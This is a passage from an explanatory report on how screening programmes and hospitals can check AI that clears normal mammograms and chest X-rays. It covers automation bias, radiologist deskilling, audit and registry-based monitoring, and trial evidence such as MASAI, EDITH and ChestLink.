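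Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience with this kind of software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls it a pilot study. The study also differs from an audit because the software only left the cancer unmarked and never declared an exam normal. An auditor who knows that the AI cleared the exam has a stronger hint, and that hint is nearly always right.

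AI output sways some readers far more than others. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's boxes around suspected findings. On films where the AI had missed something, one radiologist's accuracy was 66.7% without boxes and 16.7% with them, while the other two did slightly better with boxes. The first radiologist also accepted 99% of the AI's correct boxes, while the others accepted 83% and 85%. If that radiologist were a hospital's only auditor and saw the boxes, the hospital would learn very little about what its AI misses.

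The wording of the AI's message may matter too. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 students look for cancers in mammograms, one in ten of which showed a cancer. In some experiments, a text message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. In others, every image carried a message, including "Cancer Absent". The software was right two-thirds of the time. Students relied on it too much in all versions, but they missed fewer cancers when a message appeared only as a warning and stated definitely that a cancer was present. Patterson and Kunar had predicted that people would search more thoroughly if nothing told them the image was clear. The participants were not radiologists, but the finding suggests that "AI-normal exams for audit" is a poor title for a worklist.

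In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist made the final decision after a first reading by either the AI or a colleague. The AI and the human first readers had almost the same sensitivity, 83.6% and 84.3%. The second reading raised sensitivity to 85.2% when the AI had read first and to 90.7% when a radiologist had. Second readers added less after the AI possibly because it raised many more false alarms than the radiologists, and they had learned to discount it.

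AI support can still make radiologists more accurate. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that they detected breast cancer better with AI, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the AI has marked the right place. In an exam the AI has cleared, nothing is marked, so any cancer lies in the part of the breast that readers have learned to skim.

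### Does skill fade?

The experiments so far measured readers whose ability was presumably intact. Most of the discussion about whether ability itself declines after months of working with AI rests on a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks polyps, and afterwards used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points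 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The effect remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at 0.06 per colonoscopy, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that workload or fatigue could explain the result, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). He also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The largest drops came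 at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that these drops could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the Polish patients had stayed the same and the software had worked as it did in those trials, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would undermine the claim of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that AI may also have weakened the skills of doctors in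 the trials' comparison groups, which would mean the trials exaggerated its benefit.

In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, an error made at the bedside, from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool reliably does it. They see no harm in skill reallocation as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

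A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline over three years at a single Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI held steady, and the doctors who had started with high detection rates improved.

Radiology has one close equivalent. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, three senior radiologists stopped using AI to find lung nodules (small rounded spots) after about 26 months. They reread 980 chest CT scans they had reported before they started using AI, once right after stopping and once after three months without AI.

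| | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original reports, before AI | 37.8% |
| Reread just after stopping AI | 26.5% |
| Reread after three months without AI | 43.2% |

Nodules of 5 millimetres or less account for most of the change. The researchers had no independent record of which scans contained nodules, so the radiologists may have become worse at seeing tiny ones or may have stopped mentioning them. The rate recovered within three months to above its original level, which looks more like a change of threshold or habit than a lost ability. The final figure could also be higher because the radiologists knew they were in a study and were seeing the same scans for a third time.

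These doctors all went on examining every patient, including those with normal results, with or without software to help. Radiologists who no longer see plainly normal films are in a different situation, and it seems that nobody has yet published measurements of radiologists before and after that change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. The claim that autonomous clearing erodes radiologists' skill is therefore a plausible extrapolation.

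### Trainees who never learn normal

An experienced radiologist may lose the skill of identifying normal images, but a trainee may never acquire it. Nash and colleagues note that some regard confidently identifying a normal image as harder than spotting disease. Trainees have to learn how much healthy people vary, and an autonomous pathway removes the plainly normal films that would teach them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that people who learn ultrasound anatomy only with AI's help may never be able to recognise when the AI is wrong. The review acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

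Trainees may also learn from supervised use of AI. *Upskilling or deskilling* summarises an experiment in which eight radiology residents scored the severity of disease on 150 chest X-rays and made smaller errors with AI support. But these residents saw every film and used AI as an aid, so the result has little bearing on trainees who no longer see normal exams.

Nash and colleagues propose having trainees reread some cleared films and giving them curated teaching lists of normal ones. Trainees are cheap auditors, but they are the hospital's least experienced readers and would be looking for the errors that are hardest to find. Their rereads also need a better answer key than the AI's own verdict. At the Danish hospitals, 7.7% of the films that ChestLink cleared were abnormal by the panel's standard, so a list of 100 cleared films would teach trainees that about eight abnormal ones were normal.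 Most of those findings were trivial, but a teaching list should contain only films that follow-up has confirmed as normal. It should include some that the AI did not clear, because the cleared films are the easy ones.

### What could keep readers accurate

Mixed worklists address both exposures. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of AI-normal films along with their other work. For the programme of 100,000 women described earlier, adding 3,180 cleared exams to the 36,400 that the AI passes on would give a list with about 19.5 cancers per 1,000, and an auditor reading that list would have no special reason to expect a normal exam.

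The disguise would fail if the radiologists could see the AI's marks, because the unmarked exams would stand out. They would all have to read each exam without AI before looking at its output. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends that order for other reasons in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, where he advises residents to form their own reading before they open the AI's and to write a line whenever the two disagree. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* likewise suggests that readers record their impression before they see the AI's result. Reading this way uses up some of the time that the AI saves.

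Evans and colleagues suggest routinely inserting known cases as another remedy. Adding known cancers to an audit list can raise its prevalence and show how many of them the auditor finds. The 5% audit of mammograms would contain about 1.8 cancers among 3,180 exams, and adding 24 known cancers would bring the list up to the prevalence of ordinary screening. But 24 is too few to measure the auditor's sensitivity precisely. If the true sensitivity were 75%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take nearly 290 known cancers. Adding that many to a single year's audit would push the prevalence above 8%, and readers would probably notice.

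The choice of seeded cases also matters, because large, obvious tumours would make the auditor look more accurate than they are. Some of the Boston cases were mammograms that a radiologist had called negative a year or two before the diagnosis, although the cancer was visible in retrospect. Such cases are closer to what an AI misses. Seeding takes work, since staff have to invent identities, supply plausible histories and keep the fictitious reports out of the official record. In laboratory experiments, showing observers a short run of images with frequent targets before a search where targets are rare has changed how they perform, so an auditor might warm up on known cancers. Evans and colleagues mention this as a possibility to explore in clinics.

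A standard test set is easier to run, because readers interpret a fixed collection of exams and receive a score, but that score can be misleading. In the Boston result, sensitivity for the same 50 cancers was 88% in the test session and 70% in the clinic. Test sets are better suited to tracking d′, a radiologist's ability to separate diseased from healthy exams, because a moved threshold would not explain a fall in d′ from one year's test to the next.

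Automation complicates any rule that radiologists must read a minimum number of exams a year. Suppose that 40 radiologists share the 200,000 readings needed to double-read exams from 100,000 women, so that each does 5,000 a year and sees about 40 cancers. After automation on the Córdoba pattern, each would do about 1,800 readings and still see about 38 cancers. Their experience would fall by almost two-thirds if measured by total exams but hardly change if measured by cancers, because nearly all of the roughly 3,200 exams each reader lost would be normal. A programme could bring each reader back to about 5,000 readings by keeping only 15 readers, who would then each see more than 100 cancers a year and far fewer plainly normal exams than before.

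Residual human review would give radiologists back some of those normal exams, though not many, which is a reason to do it whatever the audit finds. A 5% audit with two readers per exam would give each of the 40 radiologists about 160 cleared exams a year, or three a week. Without seeded cases, each would see one of the AI's missed cancers about once in 11 years. The larger audit of 20,000 exams would give each radiologist about 1,000 readings a year and a missed cancer about every two years. No measurements show whether reading three normal exams a week is enough to maintain a skill.

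Concentrating the practice might work better. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and the three CT radiologists recovered after three months without it. A breast programme could suspend autonomous clearing for 18 days a year and have radiologists read every exam without seeing the AI's results. They would read about 5% of the exams the AI would otherwise clear in a year, as in the random audit, but would see them among all the other exams, at the ordinary prevalence of cancer. But if the AI developed a fault the week after, no radiologist would read a cleared exam until the following year.

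## Can pathology and cancer registries do the job in breast screening?

Breast screening programmes can check cleared exams without anyone rereading them. If the AI clears a mammogram that shows cancer, the tumour will usually keep growing until the woman notices a lump or a later screen detects it. A biopsy then shows whether she has cancer, and the hospital reports the case to a cancer registry, which the programme can match against its list of cleared exams.

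This covers every cleared exam, whereas rereading covers only 5% of them. Tissue is also stronger evidence than a second look at the same image, and the rarity of cancer among cleared exams can't make a pathologist less attentive, because only women with a suspicious finding have a biopsy. Screening has a fixed interval, so a programme knows when it has followed a woman for long enough. Researchers already rely on this kind of evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of AI and required pathology for the cancers and at least 12 months of cancer-free follow-up for the negative exams.

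### From a cleared exam to a registry match

The longest delay is the wait for symptoms. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme that invites women every two years. Of these, 14 were found within six months of the mammogram, 30 in months 7 to 12, 36 in months 13 to 18, and 39 in months 19 to 24. With only 12 months of follow-up, 63% of these women would have been counted as healthy.

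Suppose that the AI clears a mammogram with a visible tumour in January 2027, and that the woman finds a lump 15 months later.

| Step | Delay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The AI clears the mammogram | | January 2027 |
| The woman notices a lump | 15 months | April 2028 |
| A clinic takes a biopsy and a pathologist reports it | 1 month | May 2028 |
| The registry receives, checks and codes the diagnosis | 6 months | November 2028 |
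| The programme runs its yearly match | 2 months | January 2029 |

The first delay is typical of the Swiss cases. The other three are assumptions, and a slow registry could take much longer. A programme can't shorten the first 15 months, but it could cut most of the last eight by matching its list against local pathology reports every month. It would then miss women who went to a hospital elsewhere.

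A full count for a year takes even longer, because the programme has to wait until two years after the last woman is screened. The two years end in December 2029 for women screened in December 2027, so the figures for 2027 will be available in 2030. In the UK, where women have a mammogram every three years, they would be available in 2031.

Some tumours that the AI misses cause no symptoms before the next screen. The same AI then reads the new mammogram and may miss the tumour again, although it is probably larger and easier to see. A fault that affects one kind of tumour could therefore keep those cancers out of the registry for several years.

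### Two large trials with human readers

The main evidence on AI and interval cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. It assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

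| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept AI support if it raised the rate by no more than 20%, and the top of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is within that limit. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval extends from a 35% reduction to that 18% increase. The trial therefore makes a large increase unlikely but doesn't establish a reduction.

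MASAI tested AI working with radiologists, not alone. The software sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and it marked suspicious areas for them. Because a radiologist read every exam and could catch a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk, the trial's figure of 1.55 per 1,000 can't serve as an estimate for a programme in which nobody reads the low-risk exams. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. The results came out in January 2026, just over three years after the last woman joined, which gives an idea of the delay.

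The UK is now running a much larger trial, EDITH. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* confirms that nearly 700,000 women are to take part over three years, at 30 sites. The trial's official registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives the planned number as 660,000. EDITH assigns each clinic day at random to one of three arms:

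- two human readers, as now;
- a human reader, followed by AI that looks for cancers the reader missed;
- AI first, followed by one human reader for low-risk exams and two for high-risk exams.

Here too, at least one person reads every mammogram.

EDITH's main analysis will compare cancers found and women recalled, and will take place before the interval cancers are known. The final analysis must wait until every woman has had a second screen or more than three years of follow-up. According to ISRCTN, the last women will join on 30 November 2028, so the interval cancer results will come in late 2031 at the earliest. Recruitment began on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, more than six months after the registered start date. If recruitment takes the full three years that NHS England gives, the results will be delayed until late 2032. The trial also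 aims to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout, which programmes may need before then.

### Low-risk results and a state registry

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) came closer to scoring cleared exams. According to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025), the researchers ran Transpara, the software from the AITIC trial, on 31,517 screening exams from 2010 to 2019 that radiologists had read without AI. They also looked up the women in a state cancer registry for the year after their exams.

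The software classified 58.2% of the digital mammograms and 68.1% of the tomosynthesis exams as low risk, according to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*. If every exam not classified as low risk counts as positive, its sensitivity was 94.0% for digital mammograms and 89.2% for tomosynthesis. The published percentages imply that about 9 of some 15,500 low-risk digital mammograms belonged to women with cancer, as did about 4 of some 3,300 low-risk tomosynthesis exams, or roughly 0.6 and 1.2 per 1,000. AITIC's overall rate was 0.55 per 1,000, so two quite different methods produced similar results for the same family of software, though both are based on very few cancers.

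The cancers the AI missed tended to be small. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports the researchers' conclusion that radiologists can probably trust a low-risk result without risking harm in an annual programme. The annual interval matters because European programmes leave a missed tumour two or three years to grow.

The registry's count also depended on radiologists' readings, which automation would remove for low-risk exams. The UCLA radiologists' sensitivity was 88.6% on the digital mammograms, so their recalls had led to most of the diagnoses in the registry. If nobody had read the low-risk exams, a cancer in one of them would have reached the registry only after the woman developed symptoms or had another screen. Subelack and colleagues' radiologists judged 37 of the Swiss cancers to be potentially visible on the earlier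 mammogram, and 15 of those (41%) were diagnosed within a year. At that rate, a one-year match would have found about four of the nine missed cancers, and the software's miss rate would have appeared less than half as high. A programme that automates must therefore follow women for the whole screening interval, and it can't compare the new figures with older ones that radiologists' readings helped to produce.

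### The programme of 100,000 women again

At the rate in MASAI's double-reading group, about 176 interval cancers would follow each year's exams in the programme of 100,000 women described earlier. If the AI missed twice as many cancers as usual, about 35 more would go undetected. If all of these were diagnosed before the next screen, the count would rise to 211, an increase of 20%. MASAI's non-inferiority margin was also 20%, and with nearly 106,000 women the trial only just ruled out an increase of that size.

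With counts this large, the Poisson distribution is close to a bell curve whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean:

√176 = 13.3

35 ÷ 13.3 = 2.6

The doubling therefore moves the count by 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 in the 5% audit. If the programme raises the alarm at 202 interval cancers, it will have a false alarm in 3% of years, as the audit does, and a 74% chance of detecting the doubling.

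But the count could rise by at most 35, because some missed tumours go undetected until the next screen. In Google's study of NHS mammograms, 336 of the cancers that screening had not found were diagnosed between screens, while the next screen found 789. Many of those 789 were new tumours, so the figures don't show what share of missed cancers would go undetected until the next screen, but it could be large. If only half of the additional 35 were diagnosed before then, the chance of an alarm would fall to 28%, no better than the audit's.

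The programme can do better by counting only the women whose exams the AI cleared. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, ran Transpara on the earlier exams of 46 interval cancers in Bergen, Norway. It gave 19 of them a score of 1 to 7, the range that AITIC treated as cleared. On that proportion, about 73 of the 176 interval cancers would follow a cleared exam even if radiologists had read everything. Adding up to 35 for the AI's usual misses gives 108 in a normal year. (The programme-wide total needs no such addition if AI support finds enough extra cancers among the other exams, as it did in AITIC.)

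| What the programme counts | Normal year | AI's misses doubled | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by the 5% audit | 1.8 | 3.5 | 28% |
| All interval cancers, if every miss surfaces | 176 | 211 | 74% |
| All interval cancers, if half the misses surface | 176 | 194 | 28% |
| Interval cancers after cleared exams, if every miss surfaces | 108 | 143 | 90% |
| Interval cancers after cleared exams, if half the misses surface | 90 | 108 | 47% |

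Every row allows a false alarm in about 3% of years. Matching interval cancers by name to the list of people the AI cleared is clearly worth the trouble, because it removes the cancers unrelated to the AI's decisions.

The registry gives a stronger signal than the 5% audit, but only three years after the decline began, when follow-up of the first year's exams ends. By then the AI would have missed about 105 more cancers than usual, and the audit would have had a 61% chance of raising an alarm over the same three years. So the registry has a clear advantage over that period only if most missed cancers surface between screens. The programme could check a year earlier by counting all interval cancers in the first 12 months after each exam. At the Swiss pace, that count would rise from about 65 to 79, which gives a 44% chance of an alarm.

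The delay is a serious drawback when the AI fails suddenly. If the AI began clearing exams at random, the 5% audit would detect it in two to three months on average, whereas only 4 of the 37 potentially visible Swiss cancers surfaced within six months.

Stress testing a software update on a fixed set of old exams avoids the wait for new outcomes. Screening archives suit this well because follow-up has already shown which women had cancer. Google's study used scans from 2015–16, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*.

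### Missed tumours and new ones

Many interval cancers were invisible at the time of the mammogram or had not yet formed, so they shouldn't all count as AI errors. Radiologists have to review the old mammograms to tell these cancers from the ones that were visible. In the Swiss review, three radiologists with at least ten years' experience each read the old mammograms, mixed with 90 from women without cancer, and discussed every exam that at least one of them found suspicious. They classed 37 of the 119 cancers (31%) as potentially missed and saw no abnormality needing follow-up on the other 82 mammograms. Even a "potentially missed" cancer doesn't always mean that the reader failed. In 15 of the 37 cases, the programme had sent the woman for further tests at the time, and the tests had not found the cancer.

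The Norwegian reviewers worked differently. They knew where each tumour was and had the later diagnostic images beside them.

| Signs of cancer on the earlier exam | Interval cancers |
|---|---|
| Obvious | 8 (17%) |
| Subtle, not necessarily enough for a recall | 10 (22%) |
| Non-specific, not enough for a recall | 9 (20%) |
| None that warranted a recall | 19 (41%) |

The share of missed cancers is 17% if only the obvious ones count and 39% if the subtle ones are included. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the share ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on the method. A programme's miss rate could therefore double because its reviewers or method changed, even if the AI stayed the same.

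The programme doesn't need to sort the cancers to detect a change, though. New tumours appear at a rate that doesn't depend on the AI, so they add a fairly steady background that the calculation above already includes. The programme does need radiologists to sort the cancers if it wants to explain a rise or estimate the absolute number the AI misses.

Reviewing interval cancers also takes less work than the 5% audit. Reviewing all 176 a year, with normal exams mixed in at the Swiss ratio, would take three radiologists about 720 readings in total. The 5% audit takes 6,360 readings and finds about two cancers. Interval cancer review still relies on people, who can be wrong about what was visible, but most of the exams they read are from women known to have had cancer.

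How soon a cancer surfaces after screening may not reliably indicate whether it was visible at the time. The Norwegian cases seem to support treating early cancers as visible and later ones as new, since 17 of the 19 cancers with no sign that warranted a recall surfaced in the second year. But in the larger Swiss review, 41% of the potentially missed cancers and 35% of the others surfaced in the first year, a difference that chance could easily explain.

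### Borderline, unrecorded and harmless cancers

Pathologists also disagree. They usually agree on whether a tumour is invasive, but less often on where to draw the line between abnormal cells and carcinoma in situ, a growth that has not spread into the surrounding tissue. The number of cancers also depends on how a study defines them. Subelack and colleagues began with 268 interval cancers and left out 26, some of them because they were lobular carcinoma in situ, which the researchers regard as benign. The 26 exclusions are about 10% of the total, half the increase that the programme is trying to detect.

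Counting only invasive cancers avoids most of this. In MASAI, 164 of the 175 interval cancers were invasive, so the programme would lose few cases and little statistical power. It should also keep the same definition from year to year, because disagreement among pathologists matters much less if it stays constant.

Incomplete registration is harder to deal with. Some countries have no registry that covers everyone, and even good registries contain gaps and errors. The Swiss records lacked lymph node status for 24 of the 119 cancers, and one of the 49 cancers first identified as interval cancers in Bergen had actually been found by screening. In Google's study, the interval cancer figures from local NHS records were lower than the national ones. Privacy rules can also leave gaps. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that AI may read the mammograms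 of women who have opted out of sharing their health data for research, but the trial will not collect their results.

Under-recording does limited damage if it stays constant. If the registry always recorded 80% of interval cancers, the programme would count 141 in a normal year and 169 after the doubling, and the chance of an alarm would fall from 74% to about 65%. Changes in registration are a bigger problem. If registration improved from 80% to 96%, the count would rise from 141 to 169 even though the AI had not changed, and a similar fall in registration could hide a real doubling. Recent years are especially prone to error because the newest count is falsely low until late reports arrive.

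The remedy is to measure completeness separately, for example by checking a sample of hospital pathology reports against the registry, and to compare each year's exams after the same length of follow-up. The method takes little extra effort where a region already has good links between imaging and cancer records. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow Up* describes a Sacramento imaging registry linked to California's cancer data, which researchers used to score two AI products on 3,468 exams. The records showed five cancers within a year of a negative screen, or 1.4 per 1,000, according to AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*. Countries without such links would have to build them before relying on outcomes to monitor AI.

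The last objection concerns overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of EDITH's two chief investigators, says her team wants to avoid it, according to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026). Pathology can't identify these cases, because a harmless cancer looks like cancer under the microscope. They flatter a screening system by raising its sensitivity, with interval cancers counted as the misses:

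double reading in MASAI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

AI-supported screening: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

If double reading had found the same 338 cancers as AI-supported screening but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. Most of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% could therefore come from additional detections alone, even if all the additional cancers were harmless. Nobody yet knows how many were harmless, but follow-up through later screening rounds may help to establish the number.

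Monitoring the interval cancer rate instead of sensitivity helps deal with overdiagnosis. Cancers that would never cause symptoms rarely become interval cancers, so finding more of them doesn't lower the rate. Overdiagnosis affects rereading more than it affects the registry. Some of the 11 cancers that AITIC's radiologists found in cleared exams might never have caused symptoms, but an audit would count all 11 as the AI's misses.

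## What serves as the check outside breast screening?

Breast screening looks for one disease, which a biopsy can confirm and a registry records. No comparable registry collects every case of the pneumonia, heart failure or small pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) that a general chest X-ray can show. Screening for tuberculosis (TB) also uses chest X-rays, but a laboratory test can check a negative X-ray result within days.

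### What later care reveals about chest X-rays

A hospital that lets AI clear chest X-rays can look for the AI's mistakes in later CT scans, return visits, lung cancer diagnoses and incident reports.

A CT scan soon after the X-ray is the best of these checks. At the Danish hospitals, a scan five hours later revealed ChestLink's one critical miss, a pneumonia. CT can also reveal missed nodules and effusions. But pneumonia can develop or clear up within weeks, so a scan a month later may not confirm what the X-ray showed. CT also finds nodules too small for anyone to see on an X-ray, and these shouldn't count as the AI's errors. Doctors mostly scan patients who stay ill or worry them for some other reason, so misses in everyone else stay hidden.

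Return visits and admissions cover more patients. The hospital could count how many people come back with pneumonia, heart failure or a collapsed lung within 30 days of a cleared film. This would pick up dangerous misses that get worse, but not a pneumonia that a family doctor treated anyway, because the patient recovers and the cleared film looks correct in the records. Some people who return will have fallen ill after the film. At the five NHS sites in Storey and colleagues' trial, the AI missed about 2.5 significant findings per 1,000 cleared films. Suppose that 30 patients in 1,000 come back with a chest illness whatever the AI does. A flu season that raised this number from 30 to 32.5 would add as many return visits as a doubling of the AI's misses, even if every miss led to a visit.

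Lung cancer is the main condition on a chest film that registries record. A hospital could match new diagnoses against its list of cleared films, as a breast programme does, and so check every patient for this one disease. But doctors order chest films as needed rather than at a set screening interval, so the hospital must choose the follow-up period itself. The period has to be long enough for slow-growing tumours to be diagnosed, but a longer period also includes tumours that were not there when the film was taken.

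Incident reports can reveal a single serious error, but they can't establish a miss rate because nobody knows what share of errors people report.

None of the four checks will detect a missed finding that causes no further illness. This hardly matters for an old rib fracture, but it matters more for a patient with mild heart failure who could have started treatment a year earlier.

### ChestLink against 82,761 reports

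Another approach is to compare the AI with clinicians' existing reports. To test ChestLink this way, researchers at University Hospital Birmingham used language-processing software to sort 82,761 chest X-ray reports into normal and abnormal. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives the results.

| | Films | Share of cleared films |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by ChestLink | 9,821 | 100% |
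| Cleared, but abnormal according to the clinician's report | 426 | 4.3% |
| Cleared, with a clinically significant abnormality | 15 | 0.15% |

(AuntMinnie describes the 9,821 as a subset of the films that clinicians had called normal, but then none of them could have had an abnormal report. The 4.3% is 426 divided by 9,821, so 9,821 is probably the total that ChestLink cleared.)

Aditya Kale, the radiologist who led the study and co-wrote Nash and colleagues' paper, gave figures for a larger set of films in Oxipit's interview *Dr. Aditya Kale*. ChestLink cleared just under 15,000 of the roughly 140,000 films from 2018 that it could process. The rate of disagreement with the original reports was 4%, which fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist's review. Kale described this as ChestLink missing only 1% of the cases that should count as abnormal. ChestLink missed about 150 films if the 1%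 is a share of cleared films, as in AuntMinnie's account, or about 770 if it is a share of the roughly 77,000 abnormal films. The first reading is more likely and would put sensitivity at about 99.8%.

The comparison is good evidence that ChestLink rarely clears a film on which a Birmingham clinician had reported something important. It is weaker evidence about how often ChestLink clears a film that shows something important, because the review covered only the disagreements. A consultant could lower the count of missed films by deciding that the AI was right. The count could rise only if someone also reviewed the roughly 9,400 films that both ChestLink and the clinicians called normal.

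Some of those films probably contain missed findings. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* compared another AI with the radiologists' reports on 25,104 films from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The two disagreed on 5,289 films. An outside radiologist dismissed nearly all of these disagreements, at about three seconds each, but found 47 films with clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out, or 1.9 per 1,000 films compared. At the same rate, the Birmingham films that ChestLink and the radiologists both called normal would include about 18 such findings, more than the 15 significant misses that the researchers counted. The true number may well be lower, since ChestLink clears only the most clearly normal films. But the Danish study showed that radiologists and ChestLink can miss findings on the same films.

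The language-processing software could instead inflate the count. If it wrongly labelled 1% of the normal reports as abnormal, it would create about 94 false disagreements among the cleared films, more than a fifth of the 426. The consultant's review should remove these.

A hospital can't repeat the comparison once ChestLink clears films alone. It can still reread cleared films and compare the results with the baseline of 1.5 significant misses per 1,000 cleared films (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.5), but it would need about 7,200 rereads to have a good chance of noticing a doubling of that rate. Kale wanted a "shadow mode" period before any live use, when the software would run silently while clinicians reported every film. This would replace the baseline from 2018 with a current one.

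Because the films are old, the hospital already has records of what happened to these patients. Kale's team was modelling what would have followed if ChestLink had missed a given diagnosis, and the same records could test the substitutes described above. For each of the 15 significant misses, the hospital could look up whether the patient had a CT scan or came back within a month. If only three did, later care would be a poor way to monitor the AI. The test is imperfect because these patients had a correct report and presumably received treatment, and more of them might have returned without that report.

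### A radiologist within a day

Two NHS trusts avoided the problem by having a radiologist read every film that the AI cleared. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes six weeks of this arrangement. The software, red dot, comes from the London company Behold.ai, where the researchers worked. It issued reports on films requested by family doctors that it classified as normal with the highest confidence. A radiologist audited each of these films, on average 3 hours and 50 minutes after the hospital submitted it, and 99.3% of the audits were finished within 24 hours. It is unclear how the automatic reports fitted the UK's rule that a human must sign every report.

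The AI cleared 930 of 4,654 films at the cut-off the researchers chose for the analysis. The auditors called 36 of these (3.9%) abnormal. The paper's headline error rate of 0.77% is those 36 as a share of all the films. Ten of the 36 had long-standing bone findings such as old fractures or extra ribs, and nine were poor images. When the researchers switched to a definition of "normal" closer to the one the hospitals' clinicians use, the number fell from 36 to 22.

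The auditors considered none of the 36 clinically significant, but zero in 930 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.2 per 1,000. If the AI had the same rate of significant misses as ChestLink in Birmingham, the audit would still have had a 24% chance of finding none. The list of significant findings includes masses, nodules, effusions and pneumothorax but not consolidation, the usual sign of pneumonia. One radiologist did 84% of the audits, and no second reader checked the verdicts.

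Few ways of monitoring the AI would be faster or cover more films. A faulty update would show up within a day or two, and a doctor could call back a patient with a missed pneumothorax. The hospital's own staff have fewer films to report, and the doctor gets a result within seconds, but the arrangement doesn't save any reading because another radiologist reads each film later the same day. A trust could keep the fast result and cut the cost by auditing only a sample of films, but it would then face the numbers problem described earlier.

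### Tuberculosis: a laboratory test that few cleared people receive

The World Health Organization (WHO) accepts software in place of human readers of chest X-rays only for TB screening in people aged 15 and over. The software scores each X-ray for signs of TB, and people whose scores are above a threshold give sputum (coughed-up mucus), which is tested for the bacterium.

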